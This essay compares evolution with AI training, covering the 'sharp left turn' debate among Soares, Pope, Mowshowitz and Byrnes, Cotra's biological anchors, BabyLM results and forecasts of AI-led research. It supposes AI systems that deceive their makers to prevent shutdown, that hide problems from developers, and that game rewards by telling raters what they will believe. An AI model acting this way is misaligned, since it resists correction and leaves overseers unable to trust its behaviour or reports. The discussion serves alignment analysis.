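A person can spend forty years learning which plants are safe to eat, and their children will still be born knowing none of it. The genome doesn't record what a brain learns, so that knowledge disappears at death unless other people have picked it up. Humans pass on far more of what they learn than any other animal does, and in a few hundred generations they went from the first farms to the Moon. Some writers on AI take this as a sign that AI systems will make a similar leap, while others think the way it happened in humans is a reason not to expect one.

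### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a leap in ability that he calls a "sharp left turn". He expects that some team will eventually train an AI that does well far outside the situations it met in training, and that it will master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. It probably wouldn't need training for its most skilled feats, just as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares also expects the AI's alignment to fail at the same moment, but his claims about speed and misalignment could each be true without the other.

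He illustrates it with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems follow instructions, let certain characters switch them off, and give good answers to moral dilemmas, so the company decides that alignment is easy. After the turn, the systems still avoid fooling themselves about bad news, as they were trained to, because clear thinking is useful everywhere. But the training that made them accept being switched off stops working, and they may start deceiving their makers to prevent a shutdown.

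Soares explains the difference by arguing that many different tasks teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making good plans, so learners end up with similar skills whatever they practise on. In his view, those skills can serve almost any goal, and nothing equally strong pulls a learner towards the goals its makers intended. He adds that a good planner has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve much afterwards.

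Soares uses evolution as the precedent for both claims. By evolutionary standards, humans very suddenly overtook every other animal in how fast and high they could travel and how much they could carry. For alignment failing, he gives the familiar example of contraception. He adds that an AI redesigning itself could also cause a sharp turn, but that this isn't what he means. Humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

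He admits his prediction is hard to test in advance. He expects AI systems to look better and better aligned before the turn, so their good behaviour is very little evidence against it. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, but he can't say exactly what those thresholds are.

### Pope's explanation of the human jump

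Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the essay that also contains his argument about separate training runs, traces the human jump to a peculiar waste in evolution. In most species, he says, each generation goes through the same steps:

1. The animals are born and learn throughout their lives.
2. They die, and everything they learned disappears.
3. Because some left more offspring than others, the population's genes change slightly, and the next generation inherits only that change.

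Humans altered the second step by passing on part of their learning through culture. Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation (more exactly, 1.26 billion), while selection makes one. If 1 in 10,000 of the brain's updates survives in culture, about 120,000 survive per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

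The length of a generation is a reasonable round number, but the other inputs are guesses. Pope calls his figure of two updates per second conservative, and he picks 1 in 10,000 to show that even a tiny fraction would be enough. He also counts one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, although he suspects it is worth more.

We can check that last assumption against the previous section's estimates of how fast selection works. If each brain update stores one bit, which is another guess, culture keeps about 126,000 bits per generation from one person's learning. That is about 200 times the 600 bits that Hledík and colleagues' bound allows for a human-like population, and about 4 million times the rate in Worden's example of a new sense organ. So culture is very probably much faster than genetic change, but the figure of 100,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred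 in either direction.

On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and the jump came when their learning began to accumulate across generations. Pope argues that AI developers have no similar untapped source of improvement, because they put a large share of their computation into a single big run rather than training millions of tiny models, deleting them all and then making one small change to the code.

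Each new model usually starts from scratch, but recovering the work that went into older models wouldn't help much, because each generation uses much more computation than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier ones together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11 per cent of what the newest used. Reusing all of that perfectly would be like training the newest model for 11 per cent longer. Trial runs add to the waste, but even a company that used ten times as much computation on trials as on the final run would waste only about ten times what the final run used, whereas Pope's estimate of the factor for evolution is about a billion.

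### How well culture explains it

Other animals pass on some of what they learn. Songbirds copy their songs from adults, and young chimpanzees spend years watching their mothers crack nuts. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another monkey do the same thing, so some of what a brain needs to learn by watching may be much older than humans. If passing on learning was so valuable and the means existed, it is odd that the benefit went unused for so long.

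Pope can answer that these channels don't let learning build up. A chimpanzee can copy how its mother cracks nuts, but she can't explain why it works or tell it about a better method she once saw. This answer narrows his explanation, because the change that mattered would then be speech, or whatever else let each generation improve on the last.

The timing is also a problem for his argument. If culture had advanced 100,000 times as fast as genes from the moment people could teach one another, the results should have appeared almost at once. Yet early humans made much the same kind of stone handaxe for over a million years, and they probably learned to make it from one another. Either each generation passed on almost nothing new during that time, or fast cultural progress needed something else that they lacked.

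The jump in human ability could have come from crossing a threshold in how well people passed on what they knew. Suppose 100 people know a technique, and each teaches it to an average of 0.9 others before dying. After fifty rounds of teaching, probably nobody knows it. If each teaches an average of 1.1 others instead, about 11,700 people know it. A small improvement in memory or speech, or a small increase in group size, could therefore have greatly increased what a population knew. Fire, trade and the division of labour might also have made it worth learning more from other people.

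Nobody knows which of these changes mattered most, so we can't be sure that AI has already gone through the equivalent. A commenter on Pope's essay suspects it hasn't, because he thinks a learner needs a certain depth of understanding before it can choose what to study and build one insight on another. He doubts that copies of his twelve-year-old self would produce much if they had a thousand years to read the whole internet, but thinks copies of his nineteen-year-old self might produce something extremely useful. An AI that reached that depth of understanding would already have the internet to learn from, so it could gain more from culture than early humans did.

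### Whether a known cause makes the human case irrelevant

To repeat the human jump for the same reasons, Pope thinks, an AI developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately build a learner inside the training process whose own measure of success doesn't mention human values.
2. Give this inner learner billions of times as much optimisation power as the process that shapes it.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention.

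He considers this a terrible idea, even for someone who cares only about ability, because it devotes so little to improving the learner. He expects no developer to do it, so he wants to leave evolution out of forecasts of AI progress.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that all three conditions are too strict. An inner learner is just as dangerous if nobody meant to build it. It doesn't need a billionfold advantage if a smaller one is enough to outpace the outer process, and supervision can exist but be too weak. For example, genetic fitness supervises human culture in a way, since communities of celibate monks have few children to carry on their beliefs. But this check works slowly, and modern culture changes fast.

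Reasoning models, which write out long stretches of working before they answer, come closer to the second condition than the systems of 2023 did. But Pope's count of steps for a human generation is still about 120,000 times the number in a 10,000-token attempt, counting each token as a step of learning. A reader of Pope's essay points out two further differences. Developers can reward or penalise the content of the reasoning, while selection could not encode what an animal saw or thought in its offspring's genes. The model also keeps its weights after each attempt, including whatever it has learned about human values, so it doesn't start over as a newborn does.

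Mowshowitz also asks us to imagine that civilisation had grown slowly over millions of years and that people had consciously tried to spread their genes. We would surely be less worried about AI in that case, so what actually happened must be some evidence for worry.

Both writers are partly right, as we can see by treating Pope's explanation as probable rather than certain. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure of it. If it is correct, humans would have made their jump whether or not learning systems have a general tendency to jump. If it is wrong, suppose the human jump was certain with such a tendency and had a one-in-four chance without it. The overall probability of the human jump is then 1 with the tendency and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85 without it. Someone who started with even odds on the tendency should move to about 54 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if they were sure Pope was wrong.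 A good explanation of the human jump therefore removes most of its value as evidence, but not all of it unless we are certain both that the explanation is right and that the same cause is absent from AI.

### Learning without new data

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he still expects a sharp left turn. In *Sharp left turn discourse* he says that progress requires producing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without limit. Pope's account of culture covers how ideas pass between people, and language models are already good at passing ideas on. But errors spread as easily as good ideas if nobody can tell them apart.

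A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, improved in a similar way, but it had the rules of chess to determine exactly who had won. Software that checks formal proofs can provide similar feedback in mathematics. People developed mathematics without such software because they had a sense of which ideas were plausible, which improved with practice. They can also use this sense in law, business and military strategy, where no program can determine who won.

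In 2025, Byrnes thought public models couldn't yet do this, but he warned that they might soon be able to. When they can, he expects their abilities to keep growing in every field, and he thinks this growth differs from AI systems writing better AI code. Humans have had much the same brains for 100,000 years, and they got from stone tools to nuclear weapons by learning, without anyone redesigning those brains.

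Pope replied in the comments that a system can teach itself only where it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. It can then make many attempts, keep the best ones and train on them until it reaches the limit of its judgement. This works very well in chess and proof-checking, and outcome-based reinforcement learning already uses it in programming, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't. In most other fields, the system might reach that limit early.

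Another commenter asked why such an advance should be sudden, arguing that as long as there is plenty of good text, a clumsy form of self-directed learning would be less efficient than ordinary training, so developers would use it a little at first and more as it improved. Byrnes expects the change to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, but fears that people will waste that time. The comparison with evolution adds little to either side, because they are arguing about how well AI systems can judge their own work.

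### What AI systems pass on now

When Pope wrote in 2023, developers were starting to train language models on text that other models had written or corrected, and he thought this resembled culture more closely than anything else in AI. The practice is now common. In January 2025, DeepSeek released small models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its larger model R1. The small models picked up much of R1's skill at reasoning without repeating its long training. This supports Pope's view that AI systems already have a way to inherit learning, so we shouldn't expect a huge jump in ability just because someone gives them one.

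Most of what a model works out while people are using it is still lost. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the main internal platform at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If one of them spends an afternoon discovering why a piece of software keeps crashing, the lesson is lost when its session ends unless the agent wrote it down or Anthropic uses the session's record in later training. In this respect the agent is like an animal that dies without teaching its young, so Pope's claim that developers have already made the human transition is too strong.

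Several chatbots can now keep notes about earlier conversations and read them later, which saves some of these lessons. But notes don't change the model's weights, and the model can read only a limited number at once. Today's models usually have to look up their notes again each time, whereas a person who reads a good textbook remembers some of it for life. If developers found a reliable way to turn all this experience into lasting skill, progress could speed up noticeably. It still wouldn't produce anything like a billion times more learning, because nobody uses a billion times as much computation to run a model as to train it.

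### AI systems doing AI research

Pope's essay allows for fast progress if AI systems gather new data, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists. He thinks AI-led research could also speed up progress, with each improvement helping to produce the next. Human evolution had no equivalent, since people couldn't improve their own brains, so the argument for this kind of jump doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution.

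Anthropic now tries to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint, the company estimates that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work is at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

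Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to judge AI's work has its own risks. The increase may also look more abrupt than the underlying change was, because steady progress could produce a sudden rise in the share of tasks Claude leads. Suppose the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve, and Claude can lead every task below a certain difficulty. Raising that limit by 1.7 standard deviations increases its share from 1 to 26 per cent, and raising it by the same amount again increases the share to 85 per cent.

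Other parts of the work hold progress back. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude now writes it. If writing code took 80 per cent of a project's time and review took the rest, making the writing instantaneous would speed up the project only fivefold. Experiments take time as well. A commenter on Pope's essay imagines a researcher who takes a week to design an experiment with a 50 per cent chance of success, and an AI that takes an hour and has a 75 per cent chance. If the experiment itself runs for three weeks, the AI gets only about twice as many successes per day.

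These limits don't last for ever, since AI systems can take over some of the reviewing and look for quicker experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they were close to the maximum score. Reproducing a result is much easier than thinking of a question worth asking, but it is a large part of what junior researchers do.

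Mowshowitz argues that the change could count as a sharp turn without being instantaneous. AI might take over one research job after another for a few years, and then do nearly everything for some months. That would be very quick compared with the centuries of industrial civilisation, and governments and companies might have little time to react.

### Whether good behaviour would survive

Pope expects alignment to survive both kinds of fast progress. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI, and doubts that any of the advances would catastrophically interfere with any of the techniques. A more efficient way to compute gradients, for example, shouldn't make a language model less kind. He suggests picking pairs of techniques and advances at random and testing them. He worries more about AI systems that refine their own training data, because a model gets its values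 largely from data, and small changes could build up over several generations of models.

Mowshowitz objects that Pope's examples all come from models of similar ability. He fears that these techniques will fail when a model becomes much more capable than the people checking it, and tests on weaker models can't show whether they will.

Byrnes presents another of the optimists' arguments, though he doesn't accept their conclusion. It is often much easier to know what we want than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, knows he is against making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. An AI could likewise learn people's preferences about things that nobody can do yet, and these preferences would continue to guide it as its abilities grew. Byrnes replies that an AI could know what people want without wanting it too. An AI that keeps learning will also find new options and new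 ways of thinking about its goals, and a commitment that was firm in familiar situations may not last.

Culture has little bearing on this disagreement. Soares's claim that good planning can serve almost any goal would be just as true if abilities grew slowly. Speed matters because it affects what people can do about a problem. Ten modest improvements give developers ten chances to notice that something is going wrong, provided that the system doesn't hide it, while a single large jump may give them only one.

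### Verdicts

The timelines argument is about when human-level AI arrives, not how abruptly abilities rise. A steady trend could reach human level in three years, while a sudden breakthrough might not come until 2080. Pope's explanation weakens the case for a jump like the human one, which makes an arrival far ahead of current trends somewhat less likely but doesn't slow the trends themselves. The best reason to expect an abrupt rise is now AI-led research, which we can observe directly without appealing to evolution. This difference between evolution and gradient descent hardly changes the case for short timelines.

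It weakens one version of the misalignment argument more. Soares used human history as evidence that AI ability will suddenly outpace alignment, but culture probably accounts for most of the jump in human ability. People who expected alignment to fail suddenly because of the human example should therefore consider it less likely. The rest of the misalignment argument is almost unaffected, because an AI could also acquire the wrong goals during slow progress, and we can't infer what a trained system will want from an explanation of why human abilities grew so fast.

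## How much data and computation each process needs

Gradient descent needs far less experience than natural selection did, but far more than a child does. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated how much computation each kind of learning takes. Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and wanted to predict when companies could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers.

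The table uses her figures for people, GPT-3 and evolution, and adds the 8-billion-parameter model from an earlier section, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It converts text into the time a person would take to read it, at about three tokens a second.

| Learner | Experience (seconds) | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, from birth to age 32 | 10⁹ | 10²⁴ |
| GPT-3 | 10¹¹ | 10²³ |
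| Model with 8 billion parameters | 5 × 10¹² | 7 × 10²³ |
| All animals since the first neurons | 10³⁷ | 10⁴¹ |

The 8-billion-parameter model learned from 5,000 times as much experience as a 32-year-old person, and evolution drew on about 2 × 10²⁴ times as much as the model. But the two language models used an amount of computation close to the person's, because a brain does perhaps a thousand times as much computation per second of experience as GPT-3 did. These learners ended up with different skills, so the ratios are only a rough guide to efficiency.

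### Evolution's computation

Cotra calls her estimate of the computation done over the whole of evolution the evolution anchor. Nearly all animals have neurons, and animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny, so she bases the estimate on nematodes, a group of small worms. About 10²¹ of them are alive at any moment, and at 10,000 FLOP per second each, they do 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ each, would add only 7 × 10²⁴. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, the nematodes' total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

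Training AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP, equal to a hundredth of a second of evolution. If gradient descent were no more efficient than selection, AlphaStar should have been only about as clever as the first jellyfish-like animals. This is one of Cotra's reasons for thinking that an estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is probably too high. She put the chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 methods at about 90 per cent.

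Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation in 2012. They put the number of insect neurons at 10²⁴, raised it to 10²⁵ to include other animals, and asked what it would take to simulate a billion years of all this activity in one year. Their answer was between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. That is a speed, so we have to multiply it by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year before comparing it with Cotra's total, which gives 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. (The inputs they list seem to multiply to 10³⁴ at the low end, not 10³¹.)

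They also expected engineers to avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of selection's power went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. But they couldn't tell whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Applied to Cotra's total, those reductions leave 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP. The first is far too much computation to be practical, while the fastest supercomputer of the time could do the last in one second. We can't infer much about dates from a range this wide.

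### Whether the world has to be simulated too

Both estimates count only the computation inside brains. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Nuño Sempere objects that this leaves out the environment that neurons respond to. A computer learning Go has to keep track of the board as well as the player, and a computer rerunning evolution would have to work out what every animal saw, ate and ran away from.

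The amount of computation depends on how detailed that world has to be. Minecraft, a video game set in a simple world of blocks, needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second by Sempere's estimate. One such world would add almost nothing to 10²⁵, but if each of the 10²¹ worms needed its own, the total would rise to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Sempere also mentions a supercomputer built solely to predict the weather, which runs at 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. That is also tiny compared with 10²⁵, but the computer models the air in blocks kilometres wide, which is far too coarse for the few millimetres of soil a worm lives in.

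Shulman and Bostrom considered this problem and thought a close copy of nature was unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. Engineers could build an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning directly. Language models give this view some support, since developers have avoided most of the computation needed to simulate a world by using text that people wrote while living in the real one.

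In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to quantify Sempere's objection but made little progress. They instead estimated how much computation the sunlight reaching Earth could have powered. Their upper bound is 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP if life computed as efficiently as a human brain, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP if it computed as efficiently as a whole human body. Both are a little below Cotra's estimate.

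Figures this low must exclude nearly all of the sunlight. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, so 10¹⁶ seconds of sunlight would power almost 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Most sunlight never passes through an animal, so a large discount is reasonable, but the bound is only as reliable as the discount. The bound also doesn't answer Sempere's objection, which is about the computation needed for everything outside the animals.

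### Cotra's other anchors

The lifetime anchor assumes that training an AI will take about as much computation as a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this estimate a thousandfold, partly because AI systems already needed much more experience than people, and partly because artefacts tend to cost at least a thousand times as much to make as their natural counterparts. She then gave less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that somebody would probably have trained such a system already if those amounts were enough. This brought the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

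The unadjusted figure has since failed a fairly direct test. Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI, but it couldn't do most of an educated adult's work.

The genome anchor is based on a hypothetical model with one parameter for each byte of the genome, about 750 million, running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Because selection acts on whole lives, each training example lasts for years, typically about five. The median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP would be enough for about two billion such examples. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design a model like this, because each parameter would take part in millions of operations at every step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. She also calculated that a much smaller version, able to pick up new video games as people do, should cost only about $2.25 million to train, but nobody had managed to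 build one by 2020, despite various attempts.

Her three remaining anchors are based on ordinary neural networks scaled up to about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. They differ in effective horizon, her term for how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. That is clear almost at once if the model predicts the next word, but might take years if it runs a company.

| Anchor | Median computation (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
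|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of about 30 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10 per cent covers the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. Summaries of the report don't always match it. For example, Epoch AI's summary assigns 15 per cent to the shortest horizon and 20 per cent to the longest.

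### What a child hears and what a model reads

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words (about 23,000 a day for twelve years), according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). Large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many, and they still do worse than people on many tests. Some are now trained on much more. The 15 trillion tokens in the first table are about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times 100 million.

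The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest, begun in 2023, to train good language models on human amounts of text. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Many of the tests give the model two sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and check whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability.

In the first year, the best entries beat some leading large language models on tests of grammar, so a model doesn't need trillions of words to do well on them. Most of the methods that worked were not modelled on childhood. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the model that did best on language tasks in the harder version of the 2025 competition. It learned by guessing hidden words, and the training program changed which words it hid as the model improved.

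Attempts to make training more like childhood have done less well. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the 2025 entries in the track for images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. None of the entries that learned by interacting with a second model beat the entries in the main text track. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) also reports a negative result. So the fact that children can see and talk to people isn't enough to explain why they learn quickly.

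The contest doesn't reproduce a childhood very closely. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) classes only 39 per cent of the first contest's text as the kind a child would hear or read, and the 2026 collection includes 15 million words of Wikipedia in simple English. Models of this size are also poor at learning a new task from examples in a prompt, which much larger models can do. Until recently all the text was in English. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) sets the same problem with 102 million words of Chinese, which will help show whether the methods work in more than one language.

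Part of the gap between children and models may come from how much computation each uses per word. Choshen and colleagues say that entries that used more computation did better in 2024. The organisers then limited entrants to about ten passes over the text, since children don't hear everything hundreds of times. But they didn't limit computation, because entries probably use less than a child has available.

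Rough estimates support them. GPT-2 Small, one of the contest's baselines, has 124 million parameters. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so ten passes over 100 million words take roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP. A child's brain performs about 4 × 10²³ by the age of twelve, or 400,000 times as much. For years developers had more text than they had the computation to train on, so they had little reason to use extra computation on each word. If text becomes scarcer than computation, using more computation per word may close some of the gap without anyone discovering how children learn.

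### Whether evolution pretrained the child

People often reply that this comparison is unfair, because evolution had been training the child's ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. Cotra accepts that this objection has some merit. Babies may be born with some idea of what faces look like, how objects hold together and how languages work.

People can't inherit anything like the contents of a pretrained model, though. The model with 8 billion parameters can store about one bit per 520 tokens of its training text. At that rate, the genome's useful content, roughly estimated at 49 megabytes, corresponds to 200 billion tokens, or just over 1 per cent of the training text. Even the full 750 megabytes, which have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain, would correspond to only a fifth.

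People also learn quickly at tasks that selection never prepared them for, such as StarCraft. A person can become very good at the game in a few years, while AlphaStar needed about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Inherited ideas about space and objects surely help human players, but they would have to help enormously to explain such a large difference.

More plausibly, evolution supplied a good way of learning. A few thousand bits that improve how a brain learns let it learn more from every word it later encounters, so we can't judge their value by counting them. If the reply means this, it is probably right, but it then supports Byrnes and Pope, who compare selection to researchers rather than to pretraining.

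Language models also benefit from evolution, since the people who wrote their training text had evolved brains, as well as long childhoods and centuries of other people's discoveries to draw on. Anyone who includes evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP in the computation behind a child's learning should include it for a language model too.

### What became of the forecast

Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance by 2031, a 50 per cent chance by 2052 and an almost 80 per cent chance by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the same blog, concludes that most of Cotra's assumptions have held up well, but that her central date now looks about twenty years too late.

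The error came mainly from underestimating the growth of effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently current methods use it. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 extension of her model, assumed growth of about 3.6-fold a year. John Crox checked this against Epoch AI's data in 2025 and found growth of 10.7-fold a year. Physical computation alone had grown 3.6-fold a year, and training methods had become three times as efficient each year.

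Cotra had expected efficiency to improve by only about 30 per cent a year, and she warned that she had done very little research on the question. Her main source found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70 per cent a year. She chose a lower figure because progress on a narrow benchmark might overstate progress towards general ability. But later research suggested that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on ones as easy as AlexNet's.

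Small differences in yearly growth become very large over decades. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, the field would reach the median for the nine-hour horizon in 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and in 11 years at 10.7-fold. It would reach the evolution anchor in 32 years at the slower rate and 17 years at the faster one. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model's estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

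Such growth is unlikely to continue all the way to 10⁴¹. Cotra assumed that no company would spend more than 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP on a training run, that hardware prices would eventually stop falling, and that algorithms could become only so efficient.

The forecast's record also supports the anchors less than it first appears to, because six years of data have tested how fast effective computation grows but not how much of it transformative AI requires. Nobody will know that until someone builds it. The field has probably passed only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor. Growing 10.7-fold a year, effective computation reached that anchor's median in about 2025, and nothing comparable to the Industrial Revolution has happened yet. This is weak evidence against an anchor that Cotra already considered unlikely.

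### How much timelines still depend on evolution

The evolution anchor had little influence on Cotra's central date even in 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so the result hardly changes if we keep only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. Sempere thought his objection should change most people's forecasts by 0.1 to 10 per cent.

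Forecasters can now measure AI systems' performance directly instead of relying on estimates about brains. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reports at least 16 hours, the most that its current tasks can reliably measure.

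The blog post cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI will begin seriously improving itself when this horizon is between a few weeks and a few months. A working month is about 170 hours, so a model with a 16-hour horizon needs 3.4 more doublings to reach one month and five to reach three. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months. At that pace, the horizon would reach one month by the middle of 2027 and three months by the end of that year. This is a crude extrapolation from mostly software tasks that are easy to score, but it doesn't use any premise about evolution.

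Forecasts still differ by decades. The blog post describes a range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among its experts for AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, which is a demanding standard. That median assumes that AI will meet the standard this century. Much of the disagreement is about whether success on well-defined tasks will carry over to whole jobs and whether computation can keep growing so fast, and studying natural selection won't settle either question.

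At the prices Cotra used in 2020, the 10⁴¹ FLOP needed for brute force on evolution's scale would cost about 10²⁴ dollars, roughly ten billion times what the world produces in a year. Some people may still argue that this approach would work eventually, even if present methods stopped improving. But it would require enormous savings, and Shulman and Bostrom couldn't estimate the size of those savings.

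### Whether learning from human text makes AI safer

Gradient descent needs so much data that developers have had to train models on a large share of everything people have written. This probably helps with alignment in one respect. A model that has read trillions of words has learned something like a concept of honesty, because it couldn't predict novels, court reports or apologies very well without one. Later training then has to select this concept rather than create it, whereas natural selection had no existing concept of genetic fitness to select. If the model has a thousand candidate concepts, ten bits of perfectly chosen feedback are enough to pick one out, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

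However, even thousands of ratings might contain none of the ten bits that matter, because a model that says what raters will believe scores as well as one that says what is true on almost every question the raters can check. Human writing is also full of fraud, flattery and revenge, and a model has to learn those concepts to predict that writing.

It is hard to know what is in the training text. Choshen and colleagues report that models trained on the BabyLM text, a collection of 100 million words that the organisers had put together with children in mind, could produce hate speech. A later analysis found that this text contained a higher proportion of toxic sentences than the training data of larger models such as BERT, and the organisers released a cleaned version for 2026. Reading a collection of 11 trillion words would take almost 90,000 years at four words a second without sleep.

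Good feedback is much scarcer than text. A parent who corrects a child twenty times a day for fifteen years makes about 110,000 corrections. If a model needed 100,000 times as many corrections as a child, as it does words, people would have to make about 11 billion. At a minute each, these would take about 90,000 years of full-time work. A model that has already learned from text should need far fewer, but developers still supplement human judgement with automatic scores, which allow reward hacking.

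Long tasks make the shortage worse. A person can judge a paragraph in a minute but may need a year to see whether a business plan worked, and developers can't wait for a million such judgments. They can instead use simulations and shorter tasks that are scored automatically. As these make up more of a model's training, human writing influences the model less.

A more efficient learner wouldn't necessarily be safer. If an AI learned as quickly as a child, developers could teach it a lot with a few thousand careful corrections. But it might also acquire most of its abilities from games and experiments, and see so little human text that it had no concept of honesty for the corrections to reinforce.

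### Verdicts

These comparisons strengthen the timelines argument because they suggest that engineers already have a much more efficient way to produce intelligent behaviour than natural selection. The comparison with children calls for some caution because it shows that present methods are missing something, though it also shows how much they could improve. But the argument from evolution now matters far less to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. A forecaster who relies on direct measurements could ignore every biological anchor and hardly change their forecast. Anyone who treats evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP as a guaranteed upper limit should be less confident.

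The misalignment argument is somewhat weaker for models that learn mainly from human writing, because their training can build on human concepts, which natural selection could not do. The argument regains much of its strength if developers teach the most valuable skills through long, automatically scored tasks, because human text then contributes less and people can check only a small part of what the system does.

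## What designers choose that evolution could not

AI developers choose most of what a model is trained on, whereas nobody chose the foods that ancestral humans ate or the dangers they faced. Developers can also start again if they dislike the result.

| What developers choose | What they can do with it | What natural selection had |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Leave out recipes for weapons, or add stories in which AI systems behave well | Whatever our ancestors happened to experience |
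| Reward | Give high marks for honesty even where a lie would pay | Surviving offspring, in every case |
| Training environments | Stage rare situations, such as a chance to cheat unseen | The savannah, with no rehearsal for supermarkets |
| Order of training | Teach a model about ethics before letting it act on its own | Each stage had to survive, so the order followed what helped at the time |
| Testing before release | Try a copy on thousands of cases and hold it back if it fails | Every animal was already living in the real world |
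| Retraining after a failure | Restore an earlier copy and train it differently | No earlier copies |

If a chatbot starts flattering its users after an update, its developers can restore the version they saved before the update and retrain it with a different reward. Natural selection has no saved copy of an earlier genome to return to, and humans still have to get vitamin C from food tens of millions of years after our ancestors lost the ability to make it.

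Parents, too, have less control than developers. Lying and bullying can feel good to a child, and a parent can punish the behavior but can't switch off the pleasure.

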